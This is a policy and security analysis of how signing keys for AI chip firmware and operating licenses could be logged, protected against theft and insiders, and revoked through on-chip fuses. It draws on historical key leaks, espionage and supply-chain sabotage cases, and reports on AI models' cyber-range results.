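The ArmoredWitness team deals with this by publishing all its source code. Each log entry identifies the source version, compiler and settings, and a program rebuilds every logged release to check that it gets the same hash. Outsiders can't rebuild Nvidia's firmware because its source code is closed. Nvidia could let several auditors rebuild each release under confidentiality agreements and log their signed results, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors. If Nvidia published only the finished binaries, as Apple does for its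 servers, researchers could still look for backdoors, but with much more effort.

Even a log of hashes would make it hard to target one customer secretly. If a data center received firmware that nobody else had, the log would show an extra entry. A release secretly ordered by a government would leave the same trace. Policy updates are easier to review because they can be short and readable. Anyone could understand an entry that raised the limit on cluster size for one country's chips.

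Operating licenses are the hardest to log. There would be two billion a day in Petrie's off-switch estimate. Even at 96 bytes per entry, the size Valsorda uses, the log would grow by about 190 GB a day, and a monitor would have to download all of it. Entries that named chips and owners would also reveal how much computing power each owner has. Valsorda hides email addresses with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. A license signer could hide chip IDs the same way and give each owner the proofs for its own chips.

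But hiding the IDs also makes misuse harder to spot. The owner of a smuggled chip with a forged license has good reason not to report it, unlike a website's owner who discovers a forged certificate. The regulator could detect a theft by comparing the log with its own records. But if the regulator were secretly licensing chips for a favored company, outsiders would see only the total number of licenses.

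## Signing keys that leaked or were stolen

Investigators have published detailed accounts of several leaked or stolen signing keys. None of the cases below involved the key that signs an AI chip's firmware, but one happened at Nvidia, and others affected the startup firmware of servers and PCs.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, the certificate authority whose failure led to Certificate Transparency, could vouch for any website. The security company Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, found that intruders entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates in July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, but the intruders controlled the servers that sent the HSMs signing requests, so they didn't need to copy the keys.

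DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the public. It missed one for Google's websites. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. By then users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate.

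The intruders had also tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure of finding every certificate they had signed. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September. This stopped the misuse, but the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its online services. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace their certificates. A chip regulator would face similar pressure to delay if it had to withdraw a key that working data centers depended on.

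### Nvidia, 2022

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and demanded that the company make its drivers open source. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, the group released about 20 GB of the terabyte it claimed to have, including two code-signing certificates. Anyone with the matching private keys could sign Windows drivers and programs in Nvidia's name, but not GPU firmware, which the chip checks against a different key.

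The leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. Criminals were using them to sign malware within weeks of the leak. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) quotes a consultant who expected Microsoft to block the certificates soon, and notes that administrators could write their own rules to reject them in the meantime.

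Revocation did not end the misuse immediately. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes how attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware used a driver to shut down security software. One version, which surfaced that September, carried a signature from an Nvidia certificate that was already revoked. The attackers also used certificates from Chinese companies, and got versions of the driver signed through Microsoft's certification program without stealing Microsoft's key.

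Lapsus$ was an unsophisticated group. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a panel of officials and private-sector experts, reported that the group had 8 to 10 known members in April 2022 and that some of the perpetrators the board studied were teenagers. They bought stolen passwords, impersonated staff and pestered employees into approving login requests. The board found no sign that a state was behind Lapsus$.

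### MSI and the Boot Guard keys, 2023

MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, lost keys much closer to the hardware. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* describes how an extortion group called Money Message demanded $4 million, then began publishing the data it had stolen. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, count 32 private keys in the archive:

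- Four Boot Guard keys affect 116 MSI devices. They can sign the files that tell an Intel processor which startup firmware to accept.
- Another 27 keys sign firmware images for 57 MSI products.
- The last is an Intel "OEM key", which affects 14 devices from several manufacturers.

The OEM key is the most worrying for custody. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) explains that the key can sign several parts of a device's firmware and authorize privileged debugging access. Binarly, the security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, found the key in products from HP, Lenovo and three other companies, so a theft at MSI exposed devices that MSI hadn't made.

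Intel told BleepingComputer that device manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys, which aren't Intel's own signing keys. But Binarly found a different Boot Guard key in use on both Intel and Supermicro devices, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for manufacturers. A GitHub user had posted that key and four others in autumn 2022, in 6 GB of Lenovo-related firmware code.

Binarly also compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the thieves hadn't planted malicious code there. The comparison can't rule out forged firmware that someone delivered another way. MSI also can't easily make devices it has already sold reject the stolen keys, because Boot Guard relies on a fused key hash.

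A similar leak happened in 2025 without a break-in. Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, included two unencrypted Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani found the keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

### The Microsoft key behind Storm-0558, 2023

In the best investigated case, hackers known as Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. US investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs the intrusion but does not establish how the hackers got the key, which is the largest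 gap in the evidence for any of these cases.

The key, which Microsoft created in 2016, signed login tokens for consumer accounts. A token is a short message that shows a server that a user has already logged in. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, its business email service also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the thieves could open almost any mailbox on the service.

This key is the one in this section most like a key for operating licenses. It was part of an automated online system that issued large numbers of short-lived permissions, and the servers that received them checked only that the signature was valid.

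Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it changed its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so entirely that year after the process caused a major cloud outage. The board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued changing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. It also thought Microsoft could have spotted the forged tokens, because the company's own systems generate tokens differently. The case shows a practical drawback of frequent key renewals, since one failed renewal was so disruptive that Microsoft chose the risk of an old key instead.

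The theft came to light because the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed unusual access on June 15 and 16. The department had written its own alert, named "Big Yellow Taxi", which depended on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. Few other victims had these logs. According to the board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. The hackers switched almost immediately to phishing, which suggests that this worked. Any later token signed with the key had to be a forgery, so attempts to use one also helped investigators trace the hackers.

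Microsoft could act this quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. A regulator would have no such control over a chip in someone else's data center.

Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the most likely source was a crash dump, a file containing a copy of a computer's memory, saved when a program fails. It soon realized that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but took until March 2024 to correct the statement. Storm-0558 had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, and the company suspects that the theft is connected to that intrusion. If that is when the thieves took the key, they had it for about two years before anyone noticed. The board couldn't rule out that the thieves had taken other keys.

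### Test keys in finished products

Many manufacturers failed to replace a test key with their own, a mistake that Binarly named PKfail. The test key was a platform key, which on most PCs and servers sits at the top of UEFI Secure Boot, the system that decides which software may start the machine. Whoever has the private half of this key can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software. AMI, which writes firmware that other companies adapt for their own devices, supplied the test key with the label "DO NOT TRUST".

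The label began to matter in practice when one of the private keys leaked. In *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, Schneier (2024) quotes a news report that someone working for several device makers had posted the key in a public GitHub repository in December 2022. A four-character password protected the file. In October 2025 slides, Matrosov and Pagani date the publication to January 2023 and report that the repository stayed up until a copyright complaint in June of that year. A year after the complaint, manufacturers were still releasing firmware that trusted the leaked key.

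Binarly announced the problem in July 2024. Two months later, the number of models known to contain a test key had risen from 513 to 972, according to Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware*. About 490 of them trusted the leaked key. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) lists medical devices, cash machines and voting machines among the affected products.

These counts depend on which firmware Binarly could get. In its own collection of 80,000 images from more than a decade, about 10% used test keys. Users of its free checking service uploaded another 13,125 images, of which 1,380, or 10.5%, used them too. The uploads aren't a random sample, since people who suspected a problem were probably more likely to check, but the similar rates make the estimate more credible.

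Binarly (2024) notes that the basic fault had been listed in the standard catalog of vulnerabilities since 2016. Manufacturers evidently kept repeating the mistake, but the 2024 announcement apparently stopped them, since Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware released in 2025. Existing devices need an update. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, recommends new firmware from the manufacturer, and Microsoft and its partners have released a tool that replaces the platform key. Binarly demonstrated how an attacker could exploit the leaked key, but its follow-up reports don't describe any real attack that used it.

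Supermicro, a server maker, disputes that a test key is always a problem. Binarly found a certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST" in the firmware of the controllers that manage some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the private key hadn't leaked and that it protected test and production keys about equally well. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hadn't leaked, but not that the two kinds of key were protected about equally well. As of May 2025, Supermicro was still using the key.

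AMD made a related mistake in its processors. Google researchers found that the check on microcode, which controls how a processor carries out instructions, used an example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD used the same key from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4. The researchers could therefore forge updates that the processors accepted, without stealing anything from AMD. An HSM would not have helped, because the key was already public.

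### Causes and detection times

| Case | How the key escaped | Who exposed the problem | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Intruders controlled the signing servers | A user in Iran | About ten weeks after the break-in |
| Nvidia | Theft from the company's network | The thieves | Days |
| MSI | Theft from the company's network | The thieves | Weeks |
| Microsoft | Unknown | The State Department | A month after the first known misuse, perhaps two years after the theft |
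| PKfail | Public code repository | Security researchers | About a year and a half after the leak |
| Clevo | The company's own update package | An outside tip | Unknown |

The key's holder did not expose the problem in any of these cases. DigiNotar came closest, but it kept quiet and missed the most damaging certificate. If a custody scheme relied on key holders to report their own losses, many of those losses would probably be discovered late.

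The most common cause was storing private keys in ordinary files. An HSM would have prevented the leaks at MSI and Clevo and the one behind PKfail, provided nobody had exported the keys first. HSMs did not protect DigiNotar, because its intruders could use them to produce signatures. Protecting a governance key therefore means securing every machine that can submit a signing request, as well as the device that contains the key.

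Sharing keys between companies made leaks more damaging. The leaked PKfail key turned up in products from seven companies. Manufacturers also vary widely in how many keys they use. Matrosov and Pagani found 178 platform keys in Lenovo's firmware since 2021 and only 7 in Acer's. They point out that a few keys are easier to guard, but each one exposes more devices if it leaks.

Old keys also kept working long after they should have stopped. Windows accepted Nvidia's expired certificates, Microsoft's key was two years past its planned retirement, and the certificate for the leaked PKfail key had expired in 2021. A discovery in July 2026 involved the same weakness but no stolen key. Ars Technica's *Microsoft's Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found 11 startup programs, one from 2013, that had known defects but still had valid Microsoft signatures.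 Even a novice could have used them to bypass Secure Boot.

This sample is biased because it leaves out thefts that nobody discovered. Extortionists advertised the Nvidia and MSI thefts, and the PKfail and Clevo keys were publicly available. Storm-0558 was quieter, but it attacked a customer with unusually good logs. A spy who stole a firmware key and used it on one target a year might never appear in this table, so the real average time to discovery is probably longer. Companies also keep known incidents to themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board complained of "chronic underreporting" in its work on Lapsus$. Much of the firmware evidence comes from a single company, Binarly, which sells tools for finding such problems.

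### AI-driven intrusion

All these break-ins relied on human hackers, whose time is limited. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to break in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

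The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI has acknowledged that its test networks generally lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, which matters because an alert exposed Storm-0558. The test also didn't involve stealing a signing key or forging a signature.

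Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AISI considers its own result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.

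The $4 million that Money Message demanded from MSI would pay for almost 24,000 runs at $168 each. Real targets would cost more, but an attacker could still afford to fail many times. The expense of hiring a skilled team has probably protected many signing systems that weren't especially secure, and that protection is disappearing. Defenders can run the same models against their own networks first, but this only helps if they fix what the models find.

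License keys are the most exposed because their signing servers would probably be online. An intruder who took over those servers could request licenses for any chip without extracting the key, as DigiNotar's intruders did with certificates. This would be harder if the HSM limited how many licenses it signs and a separate system checked each request against the list of approved chips.

An offline firmware key is safer, but an intruder could still alter a release on the computers that build it, which are usually connected to a network.

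Easier attacks also raise the risk of forgery proportionally more for a quorum than for a single holder. Suppose AI raised each holder's yearly chance of compromise from 5% to 20%, a fourfold increase. The forgery risk for a 3-of-5 scheme with independent holders would rise about fiftyfold, from 0.12% to 5.8%. The quorum would still be safer than a single holder, but by a much smaller factor. Shared software would become an even bigger weakness, since trying the same flaw on all five holders would take very little extra effort.

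## Insiders and the two-person rule

Lapsus$ and Storm-0558 had to break in, but an employee who works on the signing system already has access. That employee can copy the private key, use it to sign something improper, or hide a flaw in code that the company then signs in the normal way, and each of these needs a different defense.

### Three insider acts

An insider who copies the key can sign firmware anywhere, for as long as chips accept that key. An HSM that does not allow key export prevents most copying. The key is most exposed when staff generate it, back it up or move it to new hardware. A second person helps a lot at those times, because the work follows a script and an observer can notice a departure from it.

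An insider can misuse the key without copying it. An engineer with permission to submit firmware could submit a version with the license check removed, and the HSM would sign it. The company can require a second approver, but that person needs an independent record to compare the request with. This could be the list of approved chips for a license, or the hash that a separate build system produced from the reviewed source code for firmware.

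Sabotaged code is the hardest case. Suppose an engineer changes the firmware so that a license with an allowance of zero never runs out, and the change looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The build system compiles it, two approvers confirm that the hash matches the build, and the HSM signs it. Everyone after the engineer has followed the rules. Adding more approvers wouldn't help, as with a quorum of outside key holders. Only someone who can read the code and has time to understand it might stop the release.

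| Control | Copying the key | Signing something improper | Sabotaging the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Prevents most copying | No help | No help |
| Two approvers who see only a hash | Help only if backups and exports need both | Help if they know which hash to expect | No help |
| Transparency log | Reveals use of the copy, if chips require logging | Reveals the extra release | Preserves evidence for later |
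| Rebuilding the release from source | No help | Exposes a file that doesn't match the source | Exposes code added during the build, but not a flaw in the source |
| Review by a second engineer | No help | Little help | The main defense, but can miss a disguised flaw |

### John Walker

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. His friend Jerry Whitworth, who had a similar job, was part of the ring until he retired in 1984. The keys were for encryption, so they let the Soviets read messages but not forge signatures. A KGB defector said the keys had let the agency decipher more than a million messages, according to *Ultra and the Walker Case*, an article by a Navy captain (Smith, 1997). The KGB paid Walker about $1 million over almost twenty years, according to FBI Studies (2015).

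Smith argues that the existing procedures would have protected the keys if people had followed them. Laura Heath, an Army major who wrote a thesis on one of the systems Walker compromised, disagrees. In her abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), she blames the design, which made it "effectively impossible to detect or prevent rogue insiders". Too many people had access to the keys, and audits could not detect copying even in theory. Heath's explanation seems stronger to me on detection, because a photocopied key list is still in the safe when the auditors count it.

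Soviet ships kept turning up in the right places to watch American exercises, but when officials investigated suspected leaks, they usually blamed careless talk or predictable supply patterns. Smith suggests that the NSA, which was responsible for the Navy's communications security, may have been biased against the idea that its own systems had failed. Replacing those systems worldwide would also have been very expensive.

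Walker's estranged wife called the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him the following May. Smith recommended that a permanent committee drawn from several intelligence agencies investigate unexplained foreign activity that might point to a leak. A governance key would need something similar, because an organization that runs a signing system has strong reasons to doubt reports that someone has compromised it.

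Replacing the keys wouldn't have ended the leak either. Smith points out that Walker and Whitworth would have passed any changes to the Soviets at once. Rotating keys shuts out an insider only once he no longer works for the key holder.

### The controls that followed

In June 1985, after the arrests, the defense secretary set up the DoD Security Review Commission. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), made 63 recommendations. The commission wrote that many addressed weaknesses apparent from recent espionage cases, but it avoided linking any recommendation to a particular defendant.

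The commission wanted a general rule, with waivers, against working alone near Top Secret material. It also wanted tighter control of copying machines, for example by requiring two people to be present. It proposed a special authorization for people with extensive access to cryptographic material, who would have to agree to take a polygraph test if asked. The Pentagon had abandoned an earlier authorization program in 1975, when it covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to bring little benefit.

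The Navy's two-person integrity rule requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles key material, according to a Navy training text, *Two-Person Integrity*. The safe has two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. The cryptographic equipment also needs two locking devices and a physical barrier.

The commission only recommended its measures. The direct link between Walker's arrest and two-person control comes from a reader's comment under a post by Schneier (2005). The reader, who said they had dealt with the aftermath, recalled that cryptographic materials required two-person control from then on. Each person had the combination to either the outer or the inner lock, and making sure that someone from each group was always available became "a scheduling nightmare".

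A chipmaker could copy this arrangement by giving one team the HSM's activation cards and another the combination to the safe that holds it. But the Navy's rule governs who can handle a key, not what they do with it once both people are present. Two people loading a key can see if one of them photographs it, but when they sign firmware they may see only a file name and a hash.

Rules like this can also become a formality. The Pentagon already required two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever someone destroyed a Top Secret document, but the commission found that many parts of the department didn't follow or enforce the certificate requirements.

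### How much a second person helps

Suppose 20 employees can request firmware signatures, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. If any of them can get a signature alone, there is an 18% chance that at least one corrupt employee can misuse the key. If signing takes any two of them, the chance that two corrupt employees could misuse it together is 1.7%. If they are split into two groups of ten and one person from each must approve, as with the Navy's locks, that chance is 0.9%.

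These figures are optimistic, because a corrupt employee can recruit others. Walker recruited his friend, his brother and his son into his ring. Assigning the second approver at random would make it harder to rely on one recruit.

Background checks don't eliminate the insider threat. In its initial clearance decisions in 1984, the Pentagon denied only 2.5% of cases involving its own staff and 0.2% of those involving contractors. The commission thought the greater threat came from people recruited as spies after they had been cleared. It noted that in almost every recent espionage case, a supervisor had known about conduct that might have exposed the spy if anyone had recognized and reported it.

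There is little measured evidence on dual control, and the commission complained in 1985 that a lack of firm data had hampered its work. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played a bribery game either alone or in pairs that had to decide together. The pairs behaved more corruptly, and their messages showed that the prospect of profit tended to crowd out altruistic arguments. A game with small stakes and no risk of prison is a poor model of a signing room, but it does suggest that the second person should have nothing to gain from a bad signature, and perhaps that the two should decide separately.

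For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application. None found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more effective. Sabotage in firmware would probably be harder to find, because firmware is much larger and the saboteur would be trying to hide the flaw.

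### Insider cases at chip and AI hardware companies

Courts have dealt with several insiders who took files from companies that design chips:

- Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. Ding pasted the material into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.
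- Biswamohan Pani downloaded confidential Intel documents in 2008 while still on Intel's payroll but already working for AMD. Pani pleaded guilty in 2012 and received a three-year prison sentence.
- Engineers who left the memory maker Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) took memory-chip secrets with them. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. In 2024 a US judge acquitted its Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua.

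These cases involved technical secrets, not signing keys. A signing key should be easier to protect because nobody needs to read it, while engineers need to read design documents to do their jobs. Firmware source code is more like the design documents, because the engineers who must be able to change it are also the people best placed to sabotage it.

The Ding case also shows how a colleague can defeat a control without meaning to help a thief. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, making it look as if Ding was working there. Similarly, if an approver lends a login or an activation card to a busy colleague, that colleague can act alone under a two-person rule, and the logs will still show two names.

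Court records are a skewed sample of insider misconduct. Stealing trade secrets is a well-established crime with a victim who may want to sue. But a company that caught an employee signing an improper release might dismiss the person and issue an update without going to court.

### The trusted maintainer of xz Utils

The clearest public example of sabotaged code is XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years the project depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021, while other accounts pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer with the authority to publish releases.

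In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. The backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so nobody else could use it.

Jia Tan had split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious program was in the project's public code repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, which Jia Tan signed with a key that users had good reason to trust. Nobody had stolen a key, and the signatures were valid.

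Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't involved in the project, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and found the backdoor. He published the discovery on March 29, before the releases had reached the stable versions of the major Linux distributions.

A second approver might not have stopped this. Collin could have compared the packaged release with the repository and found the extra script, but packages like these normally contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so a difference alone wouldn't have been suspicious. Building the package automatically from the repository would have been a better defense, since it would have left the script out. Jia Tan would then have had to put the script in the repository too, where other developers were more likely to notice it.

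A chipmaker has some advantages over a volunteer project, since it knows who its employees are, pays them and can require a review of every change. But Freund could investigate a small delay because the code was public. A customer who noticed something similar in a GPU's closed firmware would have to report it to the chipmaker, where the saboteur might be the person who investigates it. Firmware that includes open-source components can also contain a flaw introduced by a maintainer whom the chipmaker has never met.

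### Oversight from outside the company

A company can set up all these controls internally, but its management appoints the people who run them. In late 2026, during a dispute about export controls, US senators questioned whether Nvidia should be trusted to supervise itself.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. US officials were looking into whether Megaspeed had helped Beijing obtain restricted Nvidia chips. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected Alice Huang of links to China's Ministry of State Security (Moyo, *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). The allegations have not been independently established, and China rejects them. Jensen Huang told a congressional panel on December 1 that he had never given her confidential or sensitive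 information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026).

The board reinstated Huang on November 23. Nvidia said input from senior US officials had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk, and that independent directors would continue their investigation. President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

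Nothing in Nvidia's statements, these news reports or the opening statement by Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, connects the affair to signing keys. When Huang appeared before the committee on December 3, Scott asked a question relevant to custody, which was whether companies can be entrusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

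Nvidia has so far responded mostly with internal changes. On November 30, it announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to the CEO and the board, and a new vice president for global intelligence, who will report to the CEO. Its chief security officer will also report directly to the CEO. The compliance officer was originally supposed to report to a board committee (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). The board has also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks.

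Officers who report to the CEO can supervise employees, but would find it hard to refuse an order from the CEO. If Nvidia's firmware key became a governance key, two approvers inside the company would have the same difficulty. A second signer employed by someone else could refuse, and that would block the update if the chip required both signatures.

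## Revoking and replacing keys fused into silicon

If a thief has enough keys to sign releases alone, a second signer can't block a bad release, and the chips themselves have to stop accepting the stolen keys. Microsoft could revoke its stolen key quickly in 2023 because it ran the servers that checked the signatures. A chipmaker has to change chips it no longer owns, using fuses that it can set only once.

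### Slots, revocation bits and counters

A chip might have four key slots and a 64-step anti-rollback counter. Before production, the chipmaker generates four key pairs, K1 to K4, and burns the SHA-384 hash of each public key into fuses, which takes 4 × 384 = 1,536 bits. Each slot also has a revocation bit, which starts at 0. K1 signs all the firmware at first, and the other three keys are spares.

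The counter is a row of 64 more fuses, and its value is the number the chip has blown. A binary counter, which would need only seven bits to count to 64, wouldn't work because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means resetting two bits to 0, and a blown fuse can't be restored.

At each boot, the ROM hashes the public key that came with the firmware and looks for a match among the four slots. If it finds one, it checks that the slot's revocation bit is still 0, verifies the signature, and compares the firmware's version with the counter. The firmware runs only if it passes every check.

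### Replacing a stolen key without disabling the chip

Suppose someone steals K1. Burning K1's revocation bit immediately would disable the chip. The firmware in its flash memory has a K1 signature, so the ROM would reject it at the next boot and the chip would have nothing to run. A safer order is:

1. Sign a new release with K2. The chip will accept it, since K2's hash has been in the fuses since the factory.
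2. Install it alongside the old firmware, so that the chip can still start if the new copy is damaged.
3. Reboot and confirm that the chip is running the K2 release.
4. Replace the old copy with the K2 release too, so that the chip still has a valid backup after the next step.
5. Burn K1's revocation bit.
6. Have the chip report its revocation bits in a signed attestation report, so that the chipmaker knows which chips still accept K1.

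Every older release is signed with K1, so revoking K1 blocks them all and the chip doesn't need to use up a counter step. If a release has a flaw but the key is safe, the chipmaker keeps the key and raises the counter instead, again only after the new version has started.

Until step 5, the thief can also use K1. A thief who gets firmware onto the chip first could burn the revocation bits for K2, K3 and K4, and the chip would then accept only the thief's releases. The ROM therefore has to limit which bits each key's firmware can burn. One simple rule would let firmware signed with a key revoke only lower-numbered keys. A thief with K1 could then revoke nothing. K4 would need the strongest protection, even though the chipmaker might never use it, because a thief who had it could revoke the other three.

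If a regulator has key slots on the chip and the chipmaker's firmware could burn the regulator's revocation bits, the chipmaker could shut out the regulator permanently without forging anything. To prevent this, the chip would have to require a signature from one of the regulator's spare keys before revoking another.

### Running out of slots and steps

| Event | Revocation bits | Keys the chip accepts |
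|---|---|---|
| Chip leaves the factory | 0000 | K1, K2, K3, K4 |
| First theft, K1 revoked | 1000 | K2, K3, K4 |
| Second theft, K2 revoked | 1100 | K3, K4 |
| Third theft, K3 revoked | 1110 | K4 |
| Fourth theft | 1110 or 1111 | K4, which the thief also has, or none |

After the fourth theft, the chip can no longer get trustworthy updates. If the chipmaker revokes K4, the ROM will reject all firmware, including the copy already installed. If the chipmaker leaves K4 active, the chip keeps working but also accepts firmware signed by the thief. Nvidia's Jetson Thor takes the second approach, since the last of its 16 keys can't be revoked.

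Four slots are probably enough to deal with theft alone. If the key in use has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of four or more thefts in ten years is about 0.1%. But this assumes the chipmaker stores the spare keys separately.

Planned rotation uses up key slots much faster. Following NIST's advice to use a signing key for one to three years would exhaust four keys in four to twelve years.

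The counter can run out sooner. If every monthly release raises it by one, 64 steps last five years and four months. The chip can still install updates after that, but the chipmaker can't block any more old ones, so any flawed release numbered 64 remains usable for as long as the chip works. If the chipmaker raised the counter only for security fixes, and issued four a year, it would last 16 years.

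Operating licenses could also use up the same fuses. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare fuses, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license takes one fuse, 100 spare fuses would be enough for 600 days of the six-day licenses in Petrie's example. Petrie proposes making each license last longer, but this also lets a thief use each forged license for longer.

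### Chips that never hear of a revocation

A revocation bit changes only when something on the chip burns it, so someone has to deliver the instruction. If the owner of an offline chip never installs the K2 release, the chip will accept K1 indefinitely. The owner may not be trying to evade the rules. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) notes that operators often deliberately run software one or two releases behind the latest version for stability.

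An expiring license gives the owner a reason to contact the regulator, who can refuse to renew it until the chip's attestation report shows that K1 has been revoked. Owners could delay the revocation by saving up licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

Expiry works only on chips that still run genuine firmware. If the owner has already installed a thief's release that omits the license check, the chip will keep working without a renewal.

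### Secure Boot on PCs

PCs keep their list of forbidden startup programs in flash memory, which is easier to change than fuses but still has limited space. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in a program that starts many Linux systems. Blocking the vulnerable versions meant adding three certificates and 150 hashes to the list. According to the documentation for shim, another Linux startup program, these entries used about 10 KB of the 32 KB typically available. Shim's developers responded by giving each component a generation number, so that one entry could block every earlier generation, much as an anti-rollback counter does.

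Microsoft has been slow to revoke its own boot programs, even when criminals were exploiting them. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager, but the old versions still had valid signatures. Malware called BlackLotus exploited this by installing its own copy of an old version. Microsoft released revocations in May 2023 but left them off by default, and later scheduled mandatory enforcement for January 2026 at the earliest, four years after the original fix.

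Microsoft had reason to wait, because installation discs, recovery drives and backups containing the old boot manager would stop working on a PC that had applied the revocations. The user couldn't undo the revocations while Secure Boot remained on. This is the same ordering problem as on the chip, but with backups kept in many different places.

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, from 2011, expired between June and October 2026. A PC that missed the 2023 replacements still starts, because startup firmware generally ignores expiry dates. But it can't get new startup protections that depend on the new certificates, and it continues to trust old programs unless its revocation list blocks them.

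One of the replacements also required cooperation between companies. The certificate that authorizes changes to a PC's lists must normally be signed with the platform key, which belongs to the PC's manufacturer, so Microsoft had to get manufacturers to sign its new certificate for their own models. A regulator whose key depended on a chipmaker's key would similarly need the chipmaker's help, even for a routine replacement.

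### Two changes of the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into internet addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers, and the chain of signatures starts with a root key managed by ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names. Servers called resolvers look up addresses for users, and those that check signatures keep a copy of the root public key. ICANN doesn't control the resolvers, so changing the root key is a good test of replacing a key across equipment that has many owners.

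DNS resolvers can accept a new root key through the old one, which signs a list that includes the new key. A resolver trusts the new key after seeing it for at least 30 days, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026). The wait makes it harder for someone with a stolen key to get resolvers to trust a replacement before ICANN can react. As with the chip's fuses, the new key takes over before ICANN revokes the old one.

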